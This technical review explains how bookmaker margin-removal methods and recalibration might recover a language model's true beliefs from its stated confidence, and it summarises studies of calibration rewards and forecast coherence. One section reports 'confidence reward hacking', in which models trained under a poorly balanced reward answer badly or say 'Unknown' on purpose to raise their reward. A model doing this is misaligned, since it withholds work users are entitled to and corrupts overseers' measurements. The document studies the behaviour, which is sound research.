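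Shin's formula can still be right by coincidence. With two options, it gives the same probabilities as the additive method, so it is exact for a Brier reward plus a shared bonus. For example, a bonus of 0.1 turns beliefs of 0.80 and 0.20 into reports of 0.85 and 0.25, and Shin's formula recovers those beliefs. It also produces an estimate that 10.5% of bettors are insiders, which has no meaning here because there are no bettors.

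The equal-profitability method has no natural matching training incentive either, because Goto and colleagues derived it from the number of bets on each outcome, and nobody bets on a model's reports.

### Sharpening leaves no margin to remove

Suppose a model believes two options have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 but states 0.95 and 0.05. The booksum is 1, so the multiplicative method divides by 1, the additive method subtracts 0, and the power method uses an exponent of 1. The odds-ratio, Shin and equal-profitability methods also change nothing, so all six return 0.95 and 0.05.

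A reward for decisiveness could cause this. If the developer adds (c − ½)²/3 to the Brier reward, the model earns more the further its report is from one half in either direction. The best report is then

c = ½ + 1.5(p − ½)

which turns 0.80 into 0.95 and 0.20 into 0.05. The two errors cancel in the booksum, and the booksum is the only sign of distortion that a margin method uses.

Generation probabilities always sum to 1 over all possible next words, so training can distort them without producing a margin. If reinforcement learning raises the probability of the favoured answer, the other probabilities fall to compensate.

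A distortion can leave the booksum at 1 even when its cause is known precisely. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, consider classifiers, networks that give a probability to each of several categories. A developer who wants to avoid missing a rare disease may give errors on that category a higher weight w in training. The best output for each category is then

wp / Σwp

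where the sum runs over all categories. If the chance of pneumonia is 5% and its weight is 99 times that of the alternative, the best outputs are 84% for pneumonia and 16% for no pneumonia. A margin method would leave the 84% alone. Anyone who knew the weights could convert it back to 5%.

### Reports that reach 1

Stated confidence cannot exceed 1, so with a bonus of 0.2, every belief of 0.90 or more produces a report of 1. Beliefs of 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 become reports of 1.00, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.11. The booksum is 1.35 instead of 1.40, so the additive method subtracts about 0.09 from each report. This is too little for the last three options, which rose by 0.10, and too much for the first, which rose by only 0.05 and is returned as about 0.91.

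If a researcher already knew from other questions that the bonus was 0.2, they could subtract 0.10 from each of the three lower reports to get beliefs of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. That leaves 0.95 for the first option, because the beliefs sum to 1.

Two reports of 1 on the same question are a bigger problem. If a multiplicative reward with k = 2.5 had caused the large booksums that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, it would have turned every belief of 0.40 or more into a report of 1. Beliefs of 0.50 and 0.40 in rival answers would then both become 1, and even someone who knew k could recover only the sum of the two beliefs.

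Under the odds-ratio and power rewards, a belief below 1 never leads to a report of exactly 1, but rounding can still produce one. With a weight of 99, beliefs of 0.70 and 0.90 give reports of 0.996 and 0.999, which both become 100% if the model writes whole percentages.

Rounding does much less harm under an honest reward. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model can choose only from a fixed list of values, its best report is one of the two values on either side of its belief. If the list is whole percentages, the report is within one percentage point of the belief.

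### Different bonuses for different answers

Every method also assumes one parameter applies to all the options, but a reward might give a larger bonus for confidence in the answer the model chose than for confidence in the alternatives. If the bonus is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.1 for each of the other three, beliefs of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 become reports of 0.85, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10.

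These reports total 1.40, the same as with a shared bonus of 0.2. The additive method subtracts 0.10 from each and returns 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 and 0. The result for the chosen answer is 15 percentage points too high, but a reader couldn't detect the error from the results because they sum to 1.

This kind of difference is plausible because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results suggest that whatever raises the reports depends partly on who the model attributes the answer to.

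### A test with known weights

Caplin and colleagues tested their correction on networks that looked for pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained the networks with pneumonia weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, which should multiply the odds by 1, 9 and 99. They then averaged the outputs of 80 networks for each image.

With the higher weights, the uncorrected outputs were far above the actual pneumonia rates. The formula brought them close to those rates without fitting anything to the outcomes. This is good evidence that training can distort probabilities in the way the algebra predicts. But Caplin and colleagues knew the weight, so they didn't have to infer it from a booksum. They also trained the networks directly on labelled images, which is a much simpler process than reinforcement learning on a language model's written answers.

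Weighting can also change what a network learns. Autor and colleagues compared two ways of producing weighted predictions for the same kind of X-rays. They either trained with a pneumonia weight 99 times that of any other category, or trained without weights and adjusted the outputs afterwards. Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average weighted loss (0.749 versus 0.805), even though training with weights was meant to minimise that loss.

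Their explanation is that a heavy weight makes a high pneumonia estimate the best output for most images, so there is less to gain from telling the images apart. Reversing the weights exactly would therefore recover the underlying probabilities of a network that had learned less than it would have from unweighted training.

### Rewards that need no correction

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards make honest reporting the best policy without giving a model a reason to answer badly. A reward meets their basic standard if it satisfies three conditions:

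- f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal for every c between 0 and 1. Call their common value h(c).
- h(c) is never positive. If it is always negative, the honest report is the only optimum.
- As c approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

If the first condition holds, the slope of the expected reward is (c − p)·h(c), which is zero at the honest report, c = p. The second condition makes that point a maximum. All four distorting rewards fail the first condition, and Xuan and colleagues' reward meets it only if β₁ equals β₂.

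The third condition is that the model's best answer must have a higher expected reward than nonsense. Suppose the reward is only the negative Brier score, and the model assigns its best answer a 30% chance of being right. If it gives that answer and reports 0.30, its expected reward is −0.21. If it writes nonsense and reports 0, its reward is 0. Adding 1 point for a right answer raises the first expected reward to 0.09, which is higher than the reward for nonsense.

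The bonus for a right answer must be large enough relative to the Brier penalty. If the developer doubles the penalty but still gives 1 point for a right answer, the model scores higher on average by giving a nonsense answer with zero confidence whenever it believes its best answer has less than a 0.5 chance of being right. Tan and colleagues call this kind of behaviour confidence reward hacking.

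They looked for it by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with different rewards. One test set was a harder version of HotpotQA, with two of each question's sources removed at random.

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right or wrong plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right or wrong plus doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
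| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell most in relative terms on the hard questions, where an honest attempt earned the least reward. Some responses were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. Such a report is honest, but it gives no information about the answer the model could have given. The same reward cut accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems and had hardly any effect on another. The theory therefore predicts when deliberate failure would increase the reward, but not whether training will lead a model to fail deliberately.

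Rewards that meet the conditions can also be interpreted using Kalai and colleagues' confidence thresholds, which set a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages these threshold rewards over all t, which produces a proper scoring rule for the stated confidence c. Tan and colleagues proved that every reward meeting their basic standard is a weighted total of these threshold rewards, apart from constants added for right and wrong answers. If all thresholds have equal weight, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). Weights of 2(1 − t) give the reward that Guo and colleagues used.

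### Honest optima and biased results

Rewards that all favour honest reporting can still penalise errors differently. Tan and colleagues designed one family of rewards that is more lenient towards overconfidence and another that is more lenient towards underconfidence. A parameter k controls how far each family departs from the Brier reward, which treats the two errors equally. In the overconfidence family, the size of h(c) is proportional to 1/(1/k + c), so errors are penalised less at higher confidence. In the underconfidence family, it is proportional to 1/(1/k + 1 − c), so errors are penalised more at higher confidence.

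The table shows how much expected reward a model with a belief of 0.60 would lose by stating 0.80 or 0.40, calculated from their formulas.

| Reward | Loss from stating 0.80 | Loss from stating 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence family, k = 4 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Right or wrong plus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence family, k = 4 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| Equal weight on all thresholds | 0.077 | 0.038 |

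After training, the models' average confidence generally followed this order. Models trained with rewards that were lenient towards overconfidence ended up more overconfident than the other models. Tan and colleagues attribute the exception, Qwen3-4B on one set of mathematics problems, to badly formatted answers.

This result is a problem for any correction based on the reward alone. The honest report is optimal under every reward in the table, so the formula gives p = c and makes no correction. Yet the trained models' average confidence still differed from their accuracy, by amounts that depended on the reward. Perhaps training stopped before the reports reached the optimum. The models' beliefs may also have been wrong, which Tan and colleagues could not check because they compared confidence with accuracy and had no separate measure of belief.

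Accuracy can also differ from what the theory predicts. The right-or-wrong reward plus Brier gives a model no incentive to answer badly, and in Tan and colleagues' experiments it mostly preserved accuracy. But when Xuan and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search tool, accuracy on one test set was 22.3%, compared with 43.1% for a version trained without a calibration reward. They point out that the reward gives right and wrong answers the same score when the stated confidence is zero. With their own reward, which always scores a right answer at least 1 point higher than a wrong one, accuracy was 45.5%.

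### Assumptions of each method

The final table lists what each method needs to recover a language model's beliefs. All six also require that the model rates every option in a partition, that its beliefs sum to 1, and that training brings its reports to the optimum. None can detect sharpening that leaves the booksum at 1.

| Method | Matching incentive | Identifying assumptions | Observable check | Typical failure |
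|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Brier reward plus b·c | Same bonus for every option; no report held at 1 | Margin grows in proportion to the number of options | Chosen answer gets a larger bonus |
| Multiplicative | 2kc − c² if right, −c² if wrong | Same k for every option; no belief above 1/k | Booksum stays the same for any number of options | Rival answers tie at 1 |
| Odds-ratio | Proper scoring rule with extra weight on right answers | Same weight for every option | One constant fits both close and one-sided questions | Rounding hides differences near 1 |
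| Power | Brier reward applied to c^k | Same exponent for every option | One exponent fits both close and one-sided questions | Reports look much like those from a shared bonus |
| Shin | None in ordinary training; a shared bonus if there are two options | Informed bettors and a bookmaker with zero expected profit | None, because a model has no bettors | Finds insiders where none exist |
| Equal-profitability | None in ordinary training | Money on each outcome proportional to its inverse odds | None, because a model has no bets | Negative results at large margins, which force a return to the multiplicative method |

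## What happened when these corrections were tried on language models?

Margin removal can correct a model's probabilities for rival answers only if they don't sum to 1. When researchers ask about each answer separately, the total is often far from 1, though the size of the gap depends on the model and the task. Researchers have tried closing the gap by division and by subtraction, and both methods have often made the probabilities match outcomes better. But none of the experiments could compare the corrected probabilities with the model's beliefs.

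### Probabilities that don't add up

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked four models, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, requesting one probability per prompt. They then combined the answers into sums that equal zero if the probabilities are coherent, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). The sums were typically close to zero when they added as many probabilities as they subtracted, and they rose with each extra added term, as they do for people's judgments. The sums were closer to zero for larger models.

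One explanation is that each report is a mixture of the belief and 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths take this idea from a theory of human judgment in which people imagine a few cases and combine them with a prior centred on 0.5. Their formula for the average report can be written as

r = (1 − 2s)p + s

where s is the report that a belief of zero would produce. Their data fit a rival theory, in which noise corrupts the imagined cases, about equally well.

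Every margin method would give wrong estimates if reports were pulled towards 0.5. With s = 0.2, beliefs of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 become reports of 0.56, 0.35, 0.26 and 0.23. The booksum is 1.40, but the leading report is already too low, and the multiplicative and additive methods lower it further, to 0.40 and 0.46. The correct method is to calculate s as (B − 1)/(n − 2) = 0.40/2 = 0.20, then recover the original belief as (0.56 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.60. A booksum above 1 therefore doesn't prove that the model's stated confidence in its leading answer is too high.

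Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured incoherence as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. They treated the forecasts as prices offered by an automated market maker, which adjusts them after each trade. A set of forecasts fails the check if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01. Forecasts of 0.60 for an event and 0.50 for its opposite give a profit of 0.010, while forecasts of 0.99 and 0.05 give 0.016. The second pair has a total closer to 1 but gives a larger profit because the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

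More recent models still make incoherent forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a news search tool and asked it about related events in separate prompts. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 1, but the totals were off by about 0.22. For sets of three or more events, exactly one of which must happen, the totals were off by about 0.47. Both figures are root-mean-square gaps calculated from the published squared errors, which don't show whether the totals were too high or too low.

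Averaging ten runs reduced the squared error by 76% for opposites but only 21% for larger partitions. Random variation therefore explains most of the error for opposites but much less for larger partitions. Pulling each probability towards 0.5 could produce this pattern, since it leaves the total for two opposites at 1 but raises the total for three or more events.

The gap can also be almost zero. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models questions they could answer from records in the prompt, such as which of three faults a pump had. Potash asked about each fault in a separate call, yet every model's probabilities typically summed to within 0.02 of 1.

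A stricter test, which revealed incoherence that these totals did not, compared each model's direct answer with the figure implied by its own answers to the component questions. In one of Potash's questions, news sources disagreed about whether a textile plant would close. The records implied a probability of 0.258 that one newspaper was careful. The probability of closure was 0.114 if it was careful and 0.374 if it was careless, so the overall probability had to be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The average gap between the direct and implied answers was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. On the log-odds scale, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was more than four times GPT-6.1 Sol's.

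Some of these gaps persisted when Potash reworded the question. They mostly varied in size and direction from one question to the next, so no fixed correction would remove them. Rescaling the component probabilities to sum to 1 reduced the average gap by at most about a quarter. Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, though part of that link is automatic because two answers that disagree can't both be right.

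Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found booksums of 2 to 3, in contrast to these near-perfect totals. Their models were older and smaller, and had to answer exam questions from memory instead of from supplied evidence. Either difference could explain the contrast, so Potash's result doesn't show that current models would have small booksums when answering from memory.

### Asking for every option at once

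A researcher could ask for the probabilities of all the options in one prompt, but the model can then adjust its numbers until they total 1. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) includes an example, a multiple-choice question about advertising rules with nine options. The model first tried 0.60 for its leading option, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 for three others, and 0.05 for each of the remaining five. It added these up to 1.15, wrote that the total was too high, and cut the last five to 0.02 each to bring the total to 1.

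A margin method would have nothing to remove from the final numbers, because the model had already removed a margin of 0.15 by subtracting all of it from the least likely options. The multiplicative method would have lowered the leading option from 0.60 to 0.52.

For the same question, the stated confidence also depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for a single answer, the confidence in the leading option was 0.98. When it asked for the two best answers, the confidences were 0.95 and 0.35, a total of 1.30. A reader could see the excess over 1 only with the second prompt.

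Asking for a full distribution can still be useful. It reduced GPT-4.1's average calibration error on three multiple-choice tests from 0.263 to 0.136. Wang, Ma and Liu also trained smaller models with a reward of −1 whenever the probabilities didn't sum to 1. Because these models were trained to make their probabilities sum to 1, a booksum of 1 isn't evidence that their reports are undistorted.

### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

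Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, ask about each answer in a separate prompt, so that the model can't adjust the numbers to fit together. Their method assumes that

stated confidence = β × latent confidence

and that β is the same for all the rival answers to a question. This is the multiplicative method, with β as the booksum, although Wang and Stengel-Eskin didn't derive it from betting.

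Their one change to the basic formula was to divide by 1 when the booksum is below 1, which leaves the stated confidence unchanged. A low total may mean that the list of rivals omitted an answer to which the model assigns high probability. In that case, dividing by the total would wrongly raise the model's confidence.

An open-ended question has no list of options, so the model has to generate the alternative answers itself. Where the software allows it, the method uses beam search, which produces distinct answers by following several of the most probable wordings at once. When only the probabilities of a few likely words are available, Wang and Stengel-Eskin replace a word in the main answer with a likely alternative and ask the model to continue from there. When they can see only text, they ask for a list of candidates with confidences, discard those confidences, and ask about each candidate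 afresh.

Some rivals overlap. For example, "York" and "York, England" are the same answer, so counting both would make β too large. A small language model trained to judge whether one statement implies or contradicts another therefore gives each rival two weights. The first is 1 divided by the number of rivals with the same meaning, including itself, so two equivalent rivals count half each. The second is the probability that the rival contradicts the main answer, which is close to zero if the rival only rewords that answer. Both weights can fall between these values when the overlap is partial.

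The table shows how this worked for Qwen3-8B on a question about what a character in the film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case. Each confidence is the model's probability of replying "Yes" instead of "No" when asked whether the answer is correct.

| Answer | Confidence | Combined weight | Contribution to β |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gun (main answer) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
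| A stash of drugs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A set of keys | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A jar of spiders | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A jar of honey | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The total is about 5.9, so the method lowers the confidence in "A gun" from 1.00 to 0.17. That is low for an answer that was nearly right, since the reference answer was "A machine gun", but the model had stated the same initial confidence for a bomb and a stash of drugs.

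### How much the division helped

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a combined method, which averages the normalized confidence with the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. Only the figures for normalized confidence alone measure the effect of margin removal by itself. SimpleQA and TriviaQA are sets of short factual questions, and SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for the leading models.

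| Calibration error | Type of confidence | Uncorrected | Normalized | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | probability of "Yes" | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | written number | – | 0.213 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | probability of "Yes" | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | written number | 0.310 | 0.232 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | written number | 0.364 | 0.069 | 0.170 |
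| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | written number | 0.226 | 0.183 | 0.037 |
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | written number | 0.311 | 0.267 | 0.101 |

Normalization reduced the calibration error in every row with an uncorrected figure. The largest drop was GPT-4.1's, from 0.547 to 0.164, but this was for the model's probability of "Yes" rather than a confidence number it wrote. For written numbers, the average error across the four small models fell from 0.303 to 0.188 with normalization and to 0.106 with the combined method.

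A lower calibration error is weak evidence for this particular formula, because the uncorrected confidences were far too high and almost any method that lowered them would have helped. The effect on ranking is more informative, because lowering every confidence by the same proportion would not change how the answers rank. When the models wrote their confidence as a number, the chance that a right answer outranked a wrong one rose for all four small models, for example from 0.791 to 0.870 for Qwen3-8B. The confidence in rival answers therefore contained information about accuracy that the confidence in the main answer lacked.

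The method depends heavily on the overlap discount. Without it, normalization raised Qwen3-8B's calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.240 to 0.358, probably because near-duplicates inflated β and pushed confidence in many right answers too low. The ranking also became worse than with no correction. Bookmakers don't face this problem, because a home win, a draw and an away win are distinct by definition.

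### Ties at 100%

Wang and Stengel-Eskin didn't compare division with the other margin formulas, but one of their examples shows why some of those formulas would fail. They asked GPT-4.1 how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia, and it answered 2 when the correct answer was 3. When they asked separately about each whole number from 1 to 10, it stated 80% confidence in 5 and 10 and 100% confidence in each of the other eight.

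The booksum is 9.60. The power and odds-ratio methods have no solution because they would keep all eight reports of 1 at 1. Raising 1 to any power gives 1, and no finite adjustment to the log-odds changes a report of exactly 1. The additive method would subtract 0.86 from each report, leaving 0.14 for each of the eight and −0.06 for each of the other two. Shin's formula would give about 0.108 for each of the eight and 0.069 for each of the other two, with an estimated 96% of bettors being insiders.

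The multiplicative method gives 0.104 and 0.083, which is at least a sensible way to express ignorance. But the eight saturated reports remain tied, so the result doesn't show whether the model considered 3 more likely than 9.

### Suggestibility

Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the excess to suggestibility. When a model has little information about a subject, it may assign a higher probability to a claim simply because the prompt states it. It might give 60% to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

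To test this explanation, they had Qwen3-8B answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions and added up its confidence in ten candidate answers to each. The total was higher on average for questions it got wrong. They found the same pattern for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA and for claims in biographies. If wrong answers are a rough sign of ignorance, this fits the idea that models are more suggestible when they don't know the answer. But there could be other causes, since a model that confuses several plausible answers might also rate all of them too highly.

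Suggestibility is an effect of how the researcher asks the question, not a training incentive, and it can occur even if training didn't reward high confidence. Training on human preferences might make a model more willing to agree with a claim in the prompt, but the experiment didn't vary the training. Dividing by β could therefore remove the effect of the question and leave a distortion from training in place.

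Wang and Stengel-Eskin also point out that the two answers of 60% may not be irrational, because each prompt mentions a different year and so gives the model different information. On that view, the separate reports don't come from a single set of beliefs. Adding them up would then combine probabilities based on different information, whereas a bookmaker sets all the odds on a match from the same information.

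The assumption of a shared β is also doubtful. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities are 0.60 for a familiar answer and 0.10 for each of four obscure ones. If the question inflates the familiar answer by a factor of 1.5 and the obscure ones by a factor of three, the model reports 0.90 for the familiar answer and 0.30 for each obscure one, which add up to 2.10. Dividing by that total gives 0.43 for the familiar answer instead of 0.60.

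### Normalizing by formula or by instruction

Wang, Ma and Liu compared two ways of getting probabilities that sum to 1. One was to include this requirement in the prompt, and the other was to leave it out and divide each number by the total. In both cases, the model rated all the candidate answers in one response. The table shows results before and after the division. Ranking is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

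| Test | GPT-4.1: calibration error | GPT-4.1: ranking | Qwen3-4B: calibration error | Qwen3-4B: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical, multiple choice) | 0.032 → 0.084 | 0.790 → 0.832 | 0.180 → 0.097 | 0.642 → 0.632 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, multiple choice) | 0.164 → 0.129 | 0.691 → 0.778 | 0.239 → 0.124 | 0.715 → 0.750 |
| MedXpertQA (expert medical, multiple choice) | 0.472 → 0.115 | 0.558 → 0.641 | 0.753 → 0.215 | 0.531 → 0.553 |
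| HotpotQA (open-ended) | 0.234 → 0.164 | 0.758 → 0.698 | 0.335 → 0.358 | 0.741 → 0.679 |
| MedCaseReasoning (medical, open-ended) | 0.115 → 0.086 | 0.708 → 0.649 | 0.534 → 0.245 | 0.645 → 0.593 |

Dividing by the total reduced the calibration error in eight of the ten cases. The largest reductions were on MedXpertQA, where GPT-4.1 answered 39% of the questions correctly. Wang, Ma and Liu explain that a model gives more similar confidences to the options when a question is hard. Division then leaves a low confidence in the chosen answer, which is in line with the low accuracy. On MedQA, GPT-4.1 was right 93% of the time and its confidences were already close to its accuracy, so division made its calibration worse.

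Ranking improved in five of the six multiple-choice cases but worsened in all four open-ended ones. The open-ended rankings may have worsened because the model had to make up its own list of answers, with "None of the above" covering the rest. If it gave 0.40 to its only serious candidate and 0.10 to "None of the above", dividing by the total of 0.50 would raise the candidate to 0.80. A doubtful answer with few listed rivals could then outrank a better one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's rule of never dividing by less than 1 would prevent this error.

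Instructing the model to make its numbers sum to 1 worked better than division on the easier tests. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.045 with the instruction and 0.129 with division. On MedXpertQA, division worked better, with an error of 0.115 compared with 0.290 for the instruction. The model's own adjustment may preserve more of its confidence in a leading answer, as in the advertising example, which helps only when that answer is usually right.

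### A power formula with a fitted exponent

None of these experiments tested the power, odds-ratio or Shin corrections with the parameter calculated from the booksum. The closest test used a renormalized power formula with an exponent derived from known outcomes. In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) asked three models to classify short texts and write a probability for every category. They wanted to use temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a network's raw scores by a constant before the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

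A commercial model's raw scores are usually hidden, so the researchers inverted the softmax. Taking the logarithm of each written probability gives a substitute for the raw score, apart from a constant that has no effect on the result. Dividing by the temperature τ and applying the softmax again gives

p = r^(1/τ) / Σr^(1/τ)

which is the formula that Goto and colleagues fitted to football odds, with 1/τ as the exponent.

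With the most predictable sampling setting, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.57 to 1.56, much more widely than the bookmakers' 1.06 to 1.15. On film reviews, Mixtral's probabilities had to be flattened (exponent 0.72) and Claude 3 Sonnet's sharpened (1.56). The correction reduced calibration error for all three models on all three datasets, for example from 0.169 to 0.049 for Mixtral on the emotions dataset.

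When a model followed the instruction to write a complete probability distribution, its probabilities summed to 1, so there was no margin to remove. The probabilities still needed correcting, because the best exponents were sometimes above 1 and sometimes below it. Finding the size of the correction required labelled examples.

### Making forecasts coherent

Yuan and colleagues tried several corrections on GPT-5.1's forecasts of real events. For each original question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions about the opposite event, the other members of a partition where possible, and a chain of events in which each implied the next. For example, a candidate who wins by at least five percentage points also wins by at least one, so the second event must be at least as probable as the first. GPT-5.1 forecast each event separately. The test set contained 243 questions from prediction markets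 and 1,344 from other datasets, and the two groups had equal weight in the results.

One correction was projection, which makes all the forecasts in a group coherent while keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible. For a single partition, projection subtracts the same amount from every forecast, as the additive method does, provided none becomes negative. Projection extends that method to forecasts that must obey several rules at once.

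The table shows how each correction changed the Brier score on the original questions and the violations of the rules for opposites and partitions. Negative numbers are improvements. The Brier score was 0.1517 before any correction.

| Correction | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Stretching the log-odds by a factor of 1.73 | +1.7% | +27.8% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% |
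| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% | −41.5% |
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86.1% |

Projection improved the Brier score, but that isn't good evidence that it recovered GPT-5.1's beliefs. Outcomes obey the same rules as coherent forecasts, since exactly one event in a partition happens. So, by geometry, projection can never increase the total squared error over all the events in a group, whatever the forecaster believed. This guarantee doesn't apply to each event separately, and Yuan and colleagues scored only the original questions, but some improvement was still likely.

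Their own example shows the limits of the method. Suppose the forecasts are 0.40 for winning by at least one point and 0.50 for winning by at least five. Projection changes both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was right and projection makes it worse. The two numbers alone can't show which forecast caused the conflict.

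Stretching GPT-5.1's forecasts away from 0.5 made them less accurate. This counts against the idea that the forecasts were simply beliefs pulled towards 0.5, although a smaller stretch might have done better. Stretching had helped Alur and colleagues' system, perhaps because that system averaged several runs.

When Yuan and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 its forecasts together with a list of the rules, it could also make them perfectly coherent, but they became 4.0% less accurate than the original forecasts. So coherence in a joint answer doesn't show that a model has found better probabilities or reported the ones it started with.

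The most accurate method was a reconciler, a smaller language model that Yuan and colleagues trained to revise the forecasts. It read each group of questions along with GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning. Its training penalised inaccurate forecasts, broken rules and large departures from the original probabilities roughly equally. To see which parts mattered, Yuan and colleagues retrained it with one part removed at a time.

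| Version of the reconciler | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −9.3% | −86.1% |
| Without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −81.7% |
| With ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −57.8% |
| Without the penalty for broken rules | −9.7% | −51.7% |

Without GPT-5.1's reasoning as input, the reconciler lost most of its gain in accuracy, though its forecasts were still nearly as coherent. The remaining gain was about the same as the gain from projection. Removing the related questions or the penalty for broken rules made the forecasts less coherent but didn't significantly affect their accuracy. The reconciler's gain in accuracy therefore came mainly from the evidence in GPT-5.1's reasoning, which a margin method doesn't use, and from training on known outcomes.

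## Can known outcomes correct the stated odds?

If a model has answered many questions whose answers are now known, a researcher can check how often the answers it gave 90% were right and replace 90% with that figure. This recalibration doesn't require the booksum, the model's confidence in rival answers or a theory of what training rewarded. It can also correct distortions that leave the booksum at 1. But it recovers a success rate, which may differ from the model's belief.

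### Lines and steps

Platt scaling fits a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of the corrected probability = a × log-odds of the report + b

The researcher chooses the slope a and the intercept b that minimise the log-loss on the known outcomes. A slope above 1 pushes reports away from 0.5, and a slope below 1 pulls them towards it. The intercept shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. For a yes-or-no question, temperature scaling uses the same line with no intercept and a slope of 1 divided by the temperature.

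For example, a report of 0.70 has odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 and log-odds of 0.847. With a slope of √3, or 1.732, and no intercept, the log-odds become 1.467, which is a probability of about 0.81. A report of 0.30 becomes 0.19, so the probabilities of an event and its opposite still add up to 1.

A slope can therefore correct the sharpening that all six margin methods missed. Suppose a model reports 0.95 and 0.05 for two options, and the answers it gives 0.95 are right 80% of the time. A slope of 0.47 turns the reports into 0.80 and 0.20. But the same slope may not fit every report equally well. The reward for decisiveness that produced this example would also turn an underlying probability of 0.70 into a report of 0.80, which the slope would convert to 0.66 instead of 0.70.

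When there are three or more options, stretching each probability separately changes the total. With a slope of √3, reports of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.81, 0.08 and 0.02, which add up to 0.92 before rounding. The researcher then has to rescale them to add up to 1, as Goto and colleagues did in their regression on past football odds.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher report should never get a lower corrected probability, so it can follow a curve that no straight line would fit. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of four confidence levels, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and gets 50%, 65%, 55% and 80% of them right. The middle two rates are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the corrected probabilities are 0.50, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.80. This merging gives different reports the same corrected probability, and the method can also turn chance variation into steps.

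With plenty of data, the choice between isotonic regression and Platt scaling may matter little. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, recalibrated 4,974 forecasts from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models. The Brier score was 0.07556 with isotonic regression and 0.07573 with Platt scaling.

### Stretching hedged forecasts

The hedging that Alur and colleagues found in their AIA Forecaster sometimes appears in the written reasoning of its main model, OpenAI's o3. When forecasting whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record a month later, o3 reached 98%, then subtracted one percentage point to allow for unlikely surprises. When forecasting whether a bond index would rise, it lowered its initial estimate from 62% to 60%.

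Changing the prompt did little to prevent hedging, so Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds by √3. They took this value from Neyman and Roughgarden's work on combining experts' forecasts instead of fitting it to their own test questions.

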